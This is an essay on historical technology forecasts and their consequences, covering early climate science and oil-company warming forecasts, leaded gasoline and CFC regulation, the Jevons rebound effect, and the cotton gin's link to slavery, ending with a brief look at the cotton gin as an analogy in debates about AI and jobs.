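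Real predictions from the 1890s are evidence against the usual lesson of this story, that experts extend current trends and miss the invention that will change everything. In January 1896, when there were hardly any cars, the Milan newspaper Corriere della Sera correctly predicted that cars would change people's habits and rid the streets of manure. But it considered only the harm that cars would remove. Morris writes that many people at the time welcomed the car as an environmental saviour.

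### Suburbs and rising emissions

In *Anticipations* (1901), the novelist H. G. Wells reasoned that the size of a city depends on how far people can travel to work, and that railways had already stretched London well beyond the size that walking allowed. He expected cars and faster trains to stretch it further, and motor traffic to have its own special roads. He thought that by 2000 a Londoner might live almost anywhere south of Nottingham and east of Exeter.

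Wells exaggerated, but correctly predicted the direction of change. About 7 per cent of Americans lived in suburbs in 1910, and half did by 2000. Nobody could have predicted this shift in 1859 from a new lamp fuel, but once cars existed, a careful writer could infer it from the effects railways had already had.

Societies could still choose how much to drive. Electric streetcars had also produced suburbs, with houses within walking distance of the line, and many European cities kept more of their rail transport than American ones did. *Whale blubber and horse manure* emphasises the role of government, which built highways and subsidised oil drilling. It also blames General Motors for buying streetcar lines and replacing them with buses in more than forty cities. Many of those lines were already losing passengers and money, so General Motors probably hastened their decline more than it caused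 it.

By 1920 Americans had nine million gasoline vehicles. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose from about 2 billion tonnes in 1900 to 6 billion in 1950 and more than 37 billion in 2024. Oil now accounts for about a third of these emissions and coal for a larger share. The oil industry, which began with lamp oil, has therefore contributed a great deal to global warming, but coal would have warmed the planet even without Drake's well.

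### Early forecasts of warming

Evidence that carbon dioxide could warm the earth is about as old as the oil industry. In 1856 the American scientist Eunice Foote found that a glass cylinder filled with the gas became hotter in sunlight than one filled with air, and suggested that an atmosphere of carbon dioxide would make the earth hot. In 1859, the year of Drake's well, the physicist John Tyndall began to measure how much heat different gases absorb. Neither Foote nor Tyndall warned that burning fuel might change the climate.

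In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the earth by 5 to 6°C, about twice today's best estimate of 3°C. His larger mistake was to underestimate how fast emissions would grow. At the rate the world was then burning coal, he thought a large rise in carbon dioxide would take thousands of years, which he shortened to centuries in a 1908 book. The world now emits more than twenty times as much carbon dioxide each year as it did in 1896. Arrhenius also welcomed the warming, because he expected it to bring milder weather and better harvests to cold countries such as Sweden.

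Another Swedish scientist, Knut Ångström, objected in 1900 that extra carbon dioxide would make almost no difference. His assistant had passed heat radiation through a tube of the gas and found that removing a third of the gas hardly changed how much radiation it absorbed. Ångström concluded that the carbon dioxide already in the air was absorbing nearly all the heat it could, and that water vapour absorbed much of the same radiation.

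The experiment left out what happens high in the atmosphere, where the air is thin and dry. Adding carbon dioxide there raises the height from which heat escapes to space. Higher air is colder and gives off less heat, so the planet warms until it again loses as much energy as it receives.

Many scientists accepted Ångström's objection for decades. They also expected the oceans to absorb most of the carbon dioxide people added, because the oceans hold about fifty times as much of it as the air. But the deep ocean mixes with the surface too slowly to absorb it as fast as people emit it. Both mistakes were reasonable, and more research could correct them.

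In 1938 Guy Callendar, a British steam engineer, revived the idea using temperature records from 147 weather stations. He argued that the world had warmed over the previous fifty years and that carbon dioxide from fuel had caused part of the change. He estimated that a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause about 2°C of warming, which is closer to the modern figure than Arrhenius's estimate. Like Arrhenius, he thought warming would be beneficial, partly because it would delay the next ice age. Most meteorologists were unconvinced.

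During the 1950s, better measurements and early computers showed where Ångström had gone wrong, and oceanographers found that seawater takes up carbon dioxide more slowly than they had assumed. In 1958 Charles David Keeling began regularly measuring the gas on Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii. Within a few years his measurements showed that the amount in the air was rising.

### Warnings to the oil industry

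Franta, in *How the Most Important Fact of Global Warming Has Been Obscured*, uses the industry's documents to show that oil companies heard about the problem early. In 1954 scientists at the California Institute of Technology privately told the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main trade association, that fossil fuels were probably increasing the carbon dioxide in the air. In 1959 the physicist Edward Teller warned oil executives of serious warming by the end of the century and urged them to replace fossil fuels. After a White House report in 1965, the head of the institute told oil executives that the country would probably need a cleaner way to power its cars.

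Despite these warnings, the forecast was still unsettled in 1969, when an official from the US Department of Commerce told a meeting of mining and petroleum engineers that carbon dioxide might warm the earth, or that dust and smoke might cool it. The uncertainty shrank during the next decade. In 1979 a US National Academy of Sciences committee led by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would cause about 3°C of warming.

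In 1971, the French oil company Total published a forecast in its own magazine that atmospheric carbon dioxide would reach 400 parts per million (ppm) around 2010 if fossil fuel use continued to grow. The forecast also included melting polar ice and rising seas. In 1977, the Exxon scientist James Black told the company's senior managers that a doubling of carbon dioxide would warm most of the earth by 2 to 3°C.

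In 1979 Steve Knisely, also at Exxon, calculated that the world could burn only about a fifth of its recoverable fossil fuel before atmospheric carbon dioxide doubled. Non-fossil sources would have to supply half of the world's energy by 2010 to keep the concentration to 440 ppm. He was less reliable on other consequences, suggesting that melting ice caps might cause major increases in earthquakes and volcanic eruptions.

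### How accurate the forecasts were

The table compares several of these forecasts with later measurements. The average carbon dioxide concentration at Mauna Loa was about 390 ppm in 2010 and 425 ppm in 2024. For future dates, the table assumes that carbon dioxide keeps rising by about 2.5 ppm a year, close to the recent rate. A doubling means about 560 ppm. The 1978 forecast is by John Laurmann, a Stanford engineer. Franta describes the two later company reports in an article for Project Syndicate.

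| Forecast | Prediction | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Total, 1971 | 400 ppm around 2010 | 390 ppm in 2010 |
| Laurmann, 1978 | At least 2.5°C of warming, most likely by 2029 | About 1.3 to 1.5°C by 2024 |
| Knisely at Exxon, 1979 | 400 ppm around 2010 and 500 ppm around 2035 | 390 ppm in 2010; heading for about 450 ppm in 2035 |
| Exxon, 1982 | A doubling by about 2060 | Heading for a doubling in the 2070s |
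| Shell, 1988 | A doubling possibly as early as 2030 | Heading for about 440 ppm in 2030 |

Total's forecast was close after almost forty years. Carbon dioxide was at about 326 ppm in 1971, so the article predicted a rise of 74 ppm by 2010, and the actual rise was 64 ppm. Franta calls Knisely's predictions remarkably accurate, noting that carbon dioxide passed 400 ppm in 2013. That was the first daily reading above 400 ppm, and the annual average didn't reach that level until 2015. Knisely's figure for 2035 looks much too high.

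All five forecasts erred in the same direction, mostly because fossil fuel use grew more slowly than the forecasters assumed. Arrhenius had underestimated how fast it would grow. In both periods, scientists found it easier to estimate how the climate would respond to carbon dioxide than to predict how much fuel people would burn.

Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes systematically scored Exxon's temperature projections in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), published in *Science*. They collected the projections that the company's scientists reported between 1977 and 2003, some of which came from outside researchers, and compared them with later temperatures. Between 63 and 83 per cent were accurate, depending on the method. On average, the projections showed 0.2°C of warming per decade, close to what happened and the same as university and government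 scientists were predicting at the time.

These forecasts of effects succeeded over several decades, which someone who accepted the argument from past technologies would not expect. They had some advantages that most effect forecasts lack. Carbon dioxide builds up gradually and obeys well-understood physics, and by the 1970s forecasters could observe both the technology and the rising gas. Predicting how societies would respond was harder. Shell's confidential 1989 scenario, in which refugees overwhelmed national borders and civilisation proved fragile, cannot be scored as precisely as a temperature forecast.

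### Knowing and acting

In 1859 the harm from petroleum was practically unforeseeable. Foote had published a clue, but nobody could have estimated how much oil people would burn or in what machines. By 1896 a scientist could calculate the warming but not its timing. By 1979 scientists knew both well enough to justify a plan.

Laurmann pointed out in Science that the world would need about fifty years to replace one energy source with another, so the transition had to begin at once. He calculated that starting immediately could keep atmospheric carbon dioxide to about 403 ppm. Waiting one decade would raise the lowest achievable level to about 470 ppm, and waiting three would raise it to about 650 ppm.

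Governments and companies did not begin the replacement on anything like that scale, and annual emissions have nearly doubled since. Franta puts much of the blame on oil companies. From the late 1980s, he argues, they and their allies exaggerated the scientific uncertainty, commissioned economic arguments against controls, and promoted solutions that would let them keep selling fossil fuels. In 1981, Exxon had studied one such solution, capturing carbon dioxide from chimneys, and rejected it as far too expensive.

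In Project Syndicate, Franta also stresses that Exxon and Shell kept their assessments secret. Secrecy can explain only part of the delay, because the main findings were public. The White House had reported on warming in 1965, Total had printed its forecast, and Laurmann had published in a leading scientific journal. The companies concealed that their own scientists agreed with these findings. Admitting this would have made it much harder for them to dispute the science in public.

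Governments also had reasons to wait. Replacing fossil fuels would have cost voters money immediately, while most of the benefit would have gone to later generations and other countries. Oil also had far more customers, workers and political allies in 1979 than in 1859, which is a clear example of the Collingridge dilemma. In Merton's terms, the cause of failure had changed from ignorance to immediate interest, which a better forecast could not have removed.

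## Leaded gasoline and CFCs as tests of foresight and control

Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, developed two products that did harm all over the world: leaded gasoline, which went on sale in 1923, and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases used in refrigerators and spray cans for much of the twentieth century. Doctors warned about leaded gasoline before most drivers had bought any, yet some countries sold it until this decade. Nobody foresaw that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, but governments agreed to limit them just thirteen years after two chemists identified the danger.

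### The first warnings about lead

A car engine gets more work out of gasoline if the piston squeezes the fuel and air harder before the spark. But when squeezed harder, the gasoline of the 1910s burned too fast and made the engine knock. In December 1921 Midgley's laboratory found that adding two to four grams of tetraethyl lead, a liquid lead compound, to a gallon of fuel would stop the knock. Kovarik (2005) puts the cost at about a penny per gallon in *ETHYL*, a history of the additive. Midgley calculated that the additive could earn about $36 million a year.

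People had known since Roman times that lead was poisonous, and scientists at Harvard, Yale and MIT wrote to warn General Motors. The chemist Charles Kraus, who had worked on tetraethyl lead for years, called it "a creeping and malicious poison". When the US Public Health Service asked whether the additive might endanger the public, Midgley replied that the company had considered the matter very seriously but had no experimental data. The company asked Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist and an expert on poison gases, to study the additive, but he wanted more independence than the company offered, and it went ahead without him.

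Workers who made the additive were the first to die. In October 1924 men at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey began to hallucinate and turn violent, and five died within a week. Seven others had already died at plants run by General Motors and the chemical company DuPont, but nobody outside the companies had connected the deaths. Kovarik counts at least 19 deaths across the three sites. Midgley told reporters that the victims had ignored instructions, and he poured the additive over his own hands to try to show that it was harmless. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales of leaded gasoline.

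General Motors could cite a federal Bureau of Mines study that the company had funded and whose release it controlled. The Bureau judged that lead was unlikely to build up in the streets. Alice Hamilton, a Harvard professor and the leading American expert on industrial poisons, objected that the researchers had kept the test animals in well-ventilated cages and had not let lead dust collect.

### The 1925 conference

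The Surgeon General, who headed the United States Public Health Service, invited both sides to a conference in Washington on 20 May 1925. Shortly beforehand, the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, which General Motors and Standard Oil had set up to sell the additive, suspended sales. The speeches are in the Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference to Determine Whether or Not There Is a Public Health Question* (1925).

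Henderson estimated how much lead people would breathe if every car used the new fuel. He and a colleague had already measured carbon monoxide in New York's streets at about one part in 10,000. Car exhaust contains lead and carbon monoxide in a roughly fixed ratio, so he could calculate the amount of lead from that measurement. A person breathing the street air for ten hours would take in about half a milligram. By a standard estimate, one milligram a day would almost certainly cause lead poisoning. Garage workers would breathe in much more lead than pedestrians.

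A contaminated experiment helped Henderson's case. Robert Kehoe, a doctor who studied the additive for its makers, put leaded gasoline on the skin of guinea pigs and found as much lead in the untreated animals as in the treated ones. Someone had stored used cans of the additive in the same room, and draughts and the attendants' feet had carried the dust to the cages. Henderson said that health experts expected lead to spread in this way.

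Hamilton told the conference that lead is a slow, cumulative poison that rarely causes striking symptoms. A factory might protect its workers, she said, but nobody could supervise a whole country. She asked the chemists to find another additive, and pointed out that British chemists had replaced a poisonous coating for fighter planes during the war after only 12 deaths.

The industry's defenders also had evidence. Health officials in Ohio had questioned filling-station workers and found no cases of poisoning. A naval officer said he had flown for ten hours with leaded exhaust blowing in his face and felt fine. Francis Patterson, an industrial health official from Pennsylvania, asked where doctors would get their data if nobody could make or sell the fuel. Henderson replied that they could test the fuel in selected garages without selling it to the general public.

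The Surgeon General had no power to ban the fuel, because federal law covered the safety of foods but not of gasoline. A draft resolution called for sales to stop until a committee of experts had reported. Company representatives objected to being forced to suspend sales when they were already doing so voluntarily. The conference instead praised the voluntary suspension and asked for the committee.

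### How leaded gasoline returned

The committee had about seven months. Investigators examined garage and filling-station workers in two Ohio cities and found some damaged red blood cells but no obvious lead poisoning. To estimate the risk to the public, committee member Reid Hunt relied on Ethyl's own laboratory, which had concluded from a test that most of the lead stayed inside the engine. In January 1926 the committee reported "no good grounds" for a ban. It added that widespread use might create very different conditions, that longer exposure might cause chronic disease, and that the investigation must continue.

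Later measurements fell between the two sides' estimates. According to Kovarik, Hunt expected about 0.02 micrograms of lead per cubic metre of air. Henderson's figure of half a milligram a day implies about 100 micrograms per cubic metre. In 1961 the Public Health Service measured between 1.4 and 25 micrograms in the air of three cities. (Kovarik prints milligrams, which must be a slip.) Hunt's estimate was therefore at least seventy times too low, and Henderson's was at least four times too high, partly because he assumed that no lead would stick in the exhaust system.

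Sales resumed, but nobody carried out the independent research the committee had asked for. For the next forty years, most research on lead came from Kehoe, Ethyl's medical director. He argued that the body naturally copes with some lead, and that adults with less than 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood came to no harm. Between 1930 and 1976, about 90 per cent of American gasoline contained lead.

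Ethyl's executives defended the fuel by telling the public that nothing else would stop the knock. Kovarik shows that they knew of alternatives. Midgley had listed alcohol and benzene in a 1922 paper, and a few months after the conference a Standard Oil executive privately rated a benzene blend as equal to leaded gasoline or better. The alternatives had drawbacks, since benzene causes leukaemia and an alcohol blend needed 10 to 20 per cent alcohol to match a few grams of lead. But the choice of lead was about cost and profit.

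Clair Patterson, a geochemist, revived the case against lead by accident. While trying to measure the age of the earth, he kept finding his samples contaminated with lead. In 1965 he reported that the air of the northern hemisphere held about 1,000 times the natural amount. Carmakers also wanted unleaded fuel in the 1970s, because lead ruins the catalytic converters they had begun to fit to clean exhaust gases. A federal court upheld limits on lead in 1976, in a case where none of the lawyers had heard of the debate of the 1920s. By 1986 refiners had almost stopped selling leaded gasoline in the United States.

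Poorer countries took longer to phase out leaded gasoline. When the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) began a campaign against it in 2002, it was still on sale in 117 countries, by the count in Smithsonian magazine's *Leaded Gasoline Use in Vehicles Has Now Officially Ended Worldwide* (2021). North Korea, Myanmar and Afghanistan had stopped selling it by 2016, according to Africanews (2021), and Algeria was the last country to stop, in July 2021.

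### How much damage the lead did

The most common estimate comes from UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021), which credits the end of leaded gasoline with preventing 1.2 million early deaths and saving $2.45 trillion a year. These figures must refer to the worldwide phase-out, not just Algeria's, since far fewer than 1.2 million people die in Algeria each year from all causes. Africanews traces the dollar figure to a 2010 source.

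In *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* (2022), Michael McFarland, Matthew Hauer and Aaron Reuben made a narrower estimate with a clearer method. They took children's blood lead levels from national health surveys, which began in 1976, and estimated earlier levels from records of leaded gasoline consumption. They then applied other researchers' findings on how much IQ children lose at each level. They concluded that lead had lowered the combined IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by about 824 million points, an average of two to three points per person. Some of this lead came from paint and water pipes, so the figure overstates the effect of gasoline alone.

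### CFCs and the ozone layer

Early refrigerators used gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could kill people if they leaked. Around 1930 Midgley and his colleagues introduced CFCs as a safe replacement. In front of an audience of chemists, Midgley inhaled some of the new gas and used it to blow out a candle, to show that it was neither poisonous nor flammable. Manufacturers later used CFCs in air conditioners, foams and spray cans too.

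CFCs are stable enough to reach the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, then passes it to a loose oxygen atom, so the same chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground and causes skin cancer and cataracts.

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published this mechanism in 1974. It was practically unforeseeable in 1930. Chemists did not yet know that traces of another gas could destroy ozone repeatedly, and until the late 1950s they had no instrument sensitive enough to find CFCs in ordinary air. Tests on people or animals would not have revealed the danger, because the stability that let CFCs reach the ozone layer also made them safe in a kitchen.

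Lewis, in a case study of whaling that also discusses ozone, writes that American shoppers responded by boycotting spray cans and some companies redesigned their products, but many industries that relied on CFCs resisted further limits. Then in 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen to about two-thirds of its earlier level. The drop was so large that some researchers suspected an error. Scientists who accepted Molina and Rowland's theory had expected gradual thinning. They had not predicted a hole over Antarctica because their models left out the reactions in polar clouds that it depends on.

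Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, before scientists had settled what caused the Antarctic ozone hole. They agreed to freeze CFC production and then halve it, and at later meetings they agreed to phase it out completely.

Lewis argues that agreement came so quickly because affordable substitutes existed and because CFCs mattered much less to daily life than fossil fuels do. In 1987, however, chemists knew of suitable substitutes, mainly hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), but companies had yet to produce them on a large scale. The small number of producers also helped. DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, so negotiators had to win over only a few chemical companies. Those companies could expect to sell the replacements once a treaty had closed the market for CFCs.

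### How far the ozone layer has recovered

The Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that administers the treaty, reported in November 2026 that countries had phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. But CFCs stay in the air for decades. The amount of ozone-depleting substances above Antarctica has fallen only about a third of the way back to its level before the hole appeared, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The same article cites the last full scientific assessment, in 2022, which projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The next full assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

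Those dates may be too early. The treaty lets manufacturers use ozone-depleting substances as raw materials for other chemicals, because negotiators assumed that only about 0.5 per cent would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues find in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (2026) that emissions from this exemption are slowing recovery. *Repair delayed* (Down To Earth, 2026) reports that the delay could be as long as a decade, which would push full recovery towards the 2070s.

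The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor guide to the trend. WMO (2026) reports that the hole was missing 36.7 million tons of ozone at its worst in 2025, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990 to 2010. But the 2026 hole was the largest in a decade because polar winds were unusually strong. A scientist quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) estimates that it would have been one to two million square miles larger with as much chlorine in the air as in 2000.

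The HFCs that replaced CFCs do not destroy ozone, but they turned out to be very powerful greenhouse gases (International Ozone Commission, *World Ozone Day 2026*, 2026). In 2016 governments amended the treaty to reduce HFCs too, which should avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, described the dilemma that a technology is easy to change while its effects are unknown but hard to change once people know them.

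CFCs fit the first half of this well, because in 1930 a government could have banned them at almost no cost but had no reason to. They fit the second half less well. By 1974 CFCs had large markets and companies defended them, yet replacing them proved affordable. The cost of a late change depends on the available substitutes and on how many people must change their behavior, which is why carbon dioxide has been much harder to control.

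Leaded gasoline fits the dilemma poorly. By May 1925, experts had explained the danger, and acting on it would have been easy. One company controlled the additive and had already stopped selling it, and drivers had managed without it until 1923. The harm was easier to foresee than with CFCs because everyone already knew lead was poisonous, and only the way people would be exposed to it was new.

Someone defending the dilemma could reply that the committee of 1926 did not know the effects because it had no evidence on long exposure. Some of the harm was unknown, especially what small doses do to children's brains, and Patterson, the Pennsylvania official, had a point that evidence would have to come from use. But the committee recognised that its evidence was thin, and a ban on general sales, with the garage trial that Henderson had suggested, would have produced better evidence at little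 cost.

The failure had more to do with the burden of proof. Andrews, in *Better anticipating unintended consequences*, points out that courts and legislatures usually want evidence of harm before they act, even when people have anticipated it. At the 1925 conference, Grace Burnham of the Workers' Health Bureau had asked that nobody be allowed to sell leaded gasoline until it was proved safe. Instead, its critics had to prove it dangerous, while the companies that profited from it paid for most of the research.

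In the table below, a harm counts as foreseen if experts warned of it before the product was widely used, and as controlled if governments agreed on lasting limits within about fifteen years of the first clear warning.

| | Controlled | Not controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Foreseen | Neither product | Leaded gasoline: warnings from 1922, American phase-out from the 1970s, last sales in 2021 |
| Not foreseen | CFCs: in use from about 1930, warning in 1974, treaty in 1987 | Neither product |

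With CFCs, acting late was good enough because the ozone layer can recover once the chlorine is gone. Children who lost IQ points to lead do not get them back, so only a decision against leaded gasoline in the 1920s would have been early enough to protect them.

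## The cotton gin, coal and the rebound effect

When a technology makes a resource or a task cheaper, people usually use more of it, which economists call the rebound effect. Often this cancels only part of the saving. A family with a more efficient car may take a few extra trips but will probably still buy less fuel. In other cases, the extra use exceeds the saving and total consumption rises. More efficient steam engines, for example, increased Britain's coal consumption in the nineteenth century. In the American South, slavery expanded after the cotton gin greatly reduced the labour needed to clean cotton.

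A forecaster can expect a rebound effect without knowing which later inventions will produce it. To estimate whether total use will rise, they mainly need to know how strongly buyers respond to lower prices.

### Jevons and the steam engine

In *The Coal Question* (1865), the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that when people find ways to use a resource more economically, they usually end up consuming more of it. A common answer to worries about Britain's coal supply in the 1860s, according to Monthly Review, was that better engines would make the coal last longer. Jevons called this kind of reasoning "wholly a confusion of ideas".

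One of his examples was Scottish iron. Between 1830 and 1863, ironmasters cut the coal they needed for a ton of iron to less than a third, yet they burned ten times as much coal in total, so they must have made about thirty times as much iron. Railways were also raising the demand for iron, so efficiency does not explain all the growth.

Steam power could expand so much partly because it could replace other sources of power. Besides draining mines, early engines pumped water uphill to turn waterwheels. Improved engines later replaced the waterwheels. Jevons reports that by 1856 steam supplied 137,711 of the 161,435 horsepower in British textile factories. He thought that if engines became twice as efficient again, even the best water power in the country could hardly compete.

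### When a saving raises total use

The outcome depends on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly buyers respond to price. A 1 per cent fall in price increases the amount people buy by about 0.5 per cent if the elasticity is 0.5, and by about 1.5 per cent if it is 1.5. The relevant demand is for the service that the resource provides, such as pumping or spinning, because people buy coal mainly for what it can power.

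Suppose engines become E times as efficient, coal is their only running cost, and the price of coal stays the same. The price of the engines' work then falls by a factor of E. With an elasticity of n, buyers want Eⁿ times as much work. Each unit of work takes only 1/E as much coal, so total coal use changes by a factor of Eⁿ ÷ E, or Eⁿ⁻¹. Improved efficiency therefore increases coal use only if n is greater than 1.

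For example, take a town whose engines burn 100 tons of coal a year, and double their efficiency.

| Elasticity of demand | Work the engines do, compared with before | Coal burned, tons a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no rebound) | The same | 50 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as much | 71 |
| 1 | 2 times as much | 100 |
| 1.5 | 2.83 times as much | 141 |

In practice, demand usually has to respond more strongly than this, because fuel is rarely the only cost. *Quotes, data and comments*, a web page about Jevons's book, reproduces his warning not to overlook the higher price and upkeep of a better engine. If coal makes up half the cost of the engines' work, doubling their efficiency lowers the price of that work by only a quarter. Even with an elasticity of 1.5, coal use would then fall from 100 tons to 77.

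Governments can also prevent the rebound. According to OilfieldWiki's *Jevons paradox*, fuel use falls if a tax keeps the cost of using the more efficient machine as high as before. The elasticity of demand changes over time and is probably highest while a service is still expensive and can still replace alternatives. Once most homes are warm, for example, more efficient heating mainly saves fuel.

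### What Jevons got right and wrong

Jevons was right that Britain would go on using more coal. *A Tour of the Jevons Paradox* (Fix, 2024) puts the peak of British coal output in 1913, almost fifty years after Jevons's book appeared.

Jevons feared that as miners had to dig deeper, coal would become expensive and British industry would lose its lead. People often remember him for predicting that the coal would run out, but he rejected that reading in the preface to the second edition, where he called the mines "literally inexhaustible". The book also has a graph that extends the growth of coal use to the year 2000. Jevons drew it to show that such growth was impossible, as its caption, quoted on The Victorian Web, makes clear. Two royal commissions nevertheless treated his figures as a forecast and faulted him when actual consumption turned out lower.

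Jevons's worst mistakes concerned substitutes for coal. He calculated that a large ironworks would need 1,000 windmills, which would stand still in calm weather. He rejected tidal power because basins and reservoirs silt up. He thought that the wind would "for ever render aërial conveyance a commercial impossibility". Knowledge Problem's *Efficiency, Conservation, and the Inescapable Jevons Paradox* reports that he also denied that petroleum was likely to become dominant. Pennsylvania's wells had by then been producing it for six years. John Maynard Keynes later called Jevons's account of future coal shortages "overstrained and exaggerated".

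The rebound forecast held up because Jevons needed only the prices and industries of his own day to make it. To forecast what expensive coal would do to Britain, he also had to guess what people might invent to replace coal, and he guessed badly.

Jevons admitted that "we see dimly into the future", but thought people had a duty to later generations to use what foresight they had. He suggested that Britain pay off its national debt while coal was still cheap, which would have been useful whatever replaced coal. William Gladstone, the chancellor of the exchequer, took up the idea in his 1866 budget.

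### The cotton gin

Workers have to separate cotton fibres from the seeds before spinning the fibres. Long-staple cotton has smooth seeds that come away easily, but in the United States it grew only near the coast. Short-staple cotton grew across much of the South, but its fibres cling to fuzzy seeds. Existing gins drew the fibre between two rollers and left the seeds behind. In 1793 Eli Whitney built a gin on a Georgia plantation with rows of wire teeth that pulled the fibre through narrow slots and tore it from the seeds.

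That September, Whitney told his father that one man and a horse could now do more than fifty men with the old machines (*Correspondence of Eli Whitney*). In *How Eli Whitney Single-handedly Started the Civil War* (Commonplace, 2025), the historian Ariel Ron considers the figure of fifty an exaggeration but adds that even a tenth of that gain would have been significant.

The gin saved labour only in cleaning. As the National Archives' *Eli Whitney's Patent for the Cotton Gin* explains, planters still needed people to plant and pick the cotton, and cotton became so profitable that they wanted more land and more enslaved workers. This did not require an elasticity of demand above 1, because any increase in the crop meant more work in the fields.

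The table shows how both cotton and slavery grew. The output figures come from NBER's *Cotton Crop for United States*, except the 1790 figure, which comes from Macmillan's *Growth of Cotton Production in the United States, 1790–1830*. The population figures come from *United States* (Census Bureau, 2002).

| Year | Cotton output, thousands of bales | Enslaved people |
|---|---|---|
| 1790 | 3 | 697,681 |
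| 1800 | 73 | 893,602 |
| 1810 | 178 | 1,191,362 |
| 1820 | 335 | 1,538,022 |
| 1830 | 732 | 2,009,043 |
| 1840 | 1,348 | 2,487,355 |
| 1850 | 2,136 | 3,204,313 |
| 1860 | 3,841 | 3,953,760 |

The growth in the enslaved population does not measure the gin's effect. It came mainly from births, according to the American Social History Project's *Background Information on Slavery in the U.S.*, and the total American population grew about eightfold while the enslaved population grew less than sixfold. Cotton had a clearer effect on where enslaved people had to live. Between 1790 and 1860, about a million had to move from the coast to Alabama, Mississippi and other places further west.

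The prices planters paid for enslaved people also suggest that demand for their labour grew faster than the supply. *Biological Innovation and Productivity Growth in the Antebellum Cotton Economy* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2008) reports that the price of an enslaved man of prime working age rose by 1.9 per cent a year after inflation, even though the number of enslaved people kept growing. Under slavery the gain went to the owners, whereas free workers might have gained through higher wages.

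Olmstead and Rhode found a second large saving of labour in the records they collected from 142 plantations, which include daily figures for 6,200 enslaved workers. The average amount a person picked in a day quadrupled between 1801 and 1862, an increase they attribute mostly to new varieties of cotton. Planters used this saving, too, to grow more cotton.

### How much the gin contributed

From about 1785, British mills with new machinery needed much more cotton, and then a revolt cut off supplies from Saint-Domingue, now Haiti. The price rose, and several inventors set to work on better gins. This account comes from *Rest Easy Mr Whitney* (elektratig, 2008), a blog post that quotes a book on the subject by Gavin Wright, an economic historian at Stanford. Wright uses the phrase "a storybook formula" for the popular version, in which Whitney's gin rescued slavery from dying out and so led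 to the Civil War.

American cotton output was already growing before Whitney's gin could have made much difference, from 4,000 bales in 1791 to 10,000 in 1793, according to the Census Bureau. AI Impacts' *Effect of Eli Whitney's cotton gin on historic trends in cotton ginning* finds no clear change in the trend afterwards. AI Impacts estimates that the gin increased the amount of cotton one person could clean in a day by as much as the previous 10 to 25 years of progress had.

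Prices also point to British demand. Olmstead and Rhode's figures imply that the real price of cotton fell by only about a quarter between 1800 and 1860, while output grew more than fiftyfold. At any plausible elasticity of demand, so small a fall in price could not have produced so much growth. Buyers must have wanted far more cotton at any given price, largely because machines had made spinning and weaving cheap. The cotton boom was therefore partly a rebound effect, due more to British spinning machines than to the gin.

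Ron agrees that British demand mattered more than any way of cleaning cotton. He points out that the United States had become Britain's largest supplier by 1802, and that planters still used roller gins in the 1820s because Whitney's design damaged the fibre. He traces the legend to a patent lawsuit in which Whitney's business partner tried to win sympathy by arguing that cotton would have failed in much of the South without the invention.

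This may understate the gin's importance in later decades. We can infer little from a crop of 10,000 bales about whether planters could have cleaned almost four million with rollers. AI Impacts also reports that most plantations had one of the new gins within five years. If so, the gins may already have helped by 1802. Planters would probably have expanded without Whitney, because others were improving gins too, but they needed better gins from somebody, as well as new land in the west and cotton varieties that suited it.

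None of these causes explains why enslaved people did the work. Wright (2020), in *Tawney Lecture 2019*, argues that cotton did not need slavery, because farmers could grow it efficiently on farms of any size. Planters used enslaved workers because they already owned them and needed a crop to replace declining ones such as tobacco. After emancipation, white farmers in the hills grew much of the new cotton, and by the 1880s the price of cotton in Liverpool had returned to its prewar level.

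In Behavioral Scientist's *Slavery and Economic Growth in the Early United States*, Wright suggests that if the country had abolished slavery in 1790, family farmers might have settled the cotton region as they did Ohio and Indiana, where a 1787 law banned slavery. Higher demand for farm labour would then have drawn in free settlers.

An observer in 1793 could have predicted the direction of the change. The planters Whitney met agreed that a faster machine would be "a great thing both to the Country and to the inventor". Whitney wrote to his father that the gin would save labour "without throwing any class of People out of business". He was right, but the letter is about his prospects of making money and never mentions slavery.

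### The cotton gin as a warning about AI

Some writers on AI risk use the gin as a warning. They argue that someone in 1793 who cared above all about the people forced to process cotton would have welcomed a machine to do the work, and would have been badly wrong about the result. Likewise, they argue, anyone estimating how much life will improve when AI does people's jobs should allow for the possibility that it will get worse. Some of them add that Whitney meant the gin to reduce slavery, but his letter does not support this.

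Critics reply that the comparison leaves out the most useful part, which is how the harm came about. Prices changed and planters responded, and people can often roughly predict such responses. Others object that such comparisons usually focus on unemployment, which is a minor worry if AI might kill everyone. This second objection is about priorities, which people cannot settle by studying the history of cotton.

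The history of the cotton gin suggests that AI's effect on jobs depends partly on the tasks AI does not do. If software becomes cheap to write, companies will want more of it, and perhaps more people to decide what it should do and to check it. But planters had no machine that could pick cotton, whereas AI companies are trying to automate the remaining tasks too. If they succeed, demand for human work could fall even while output grows.

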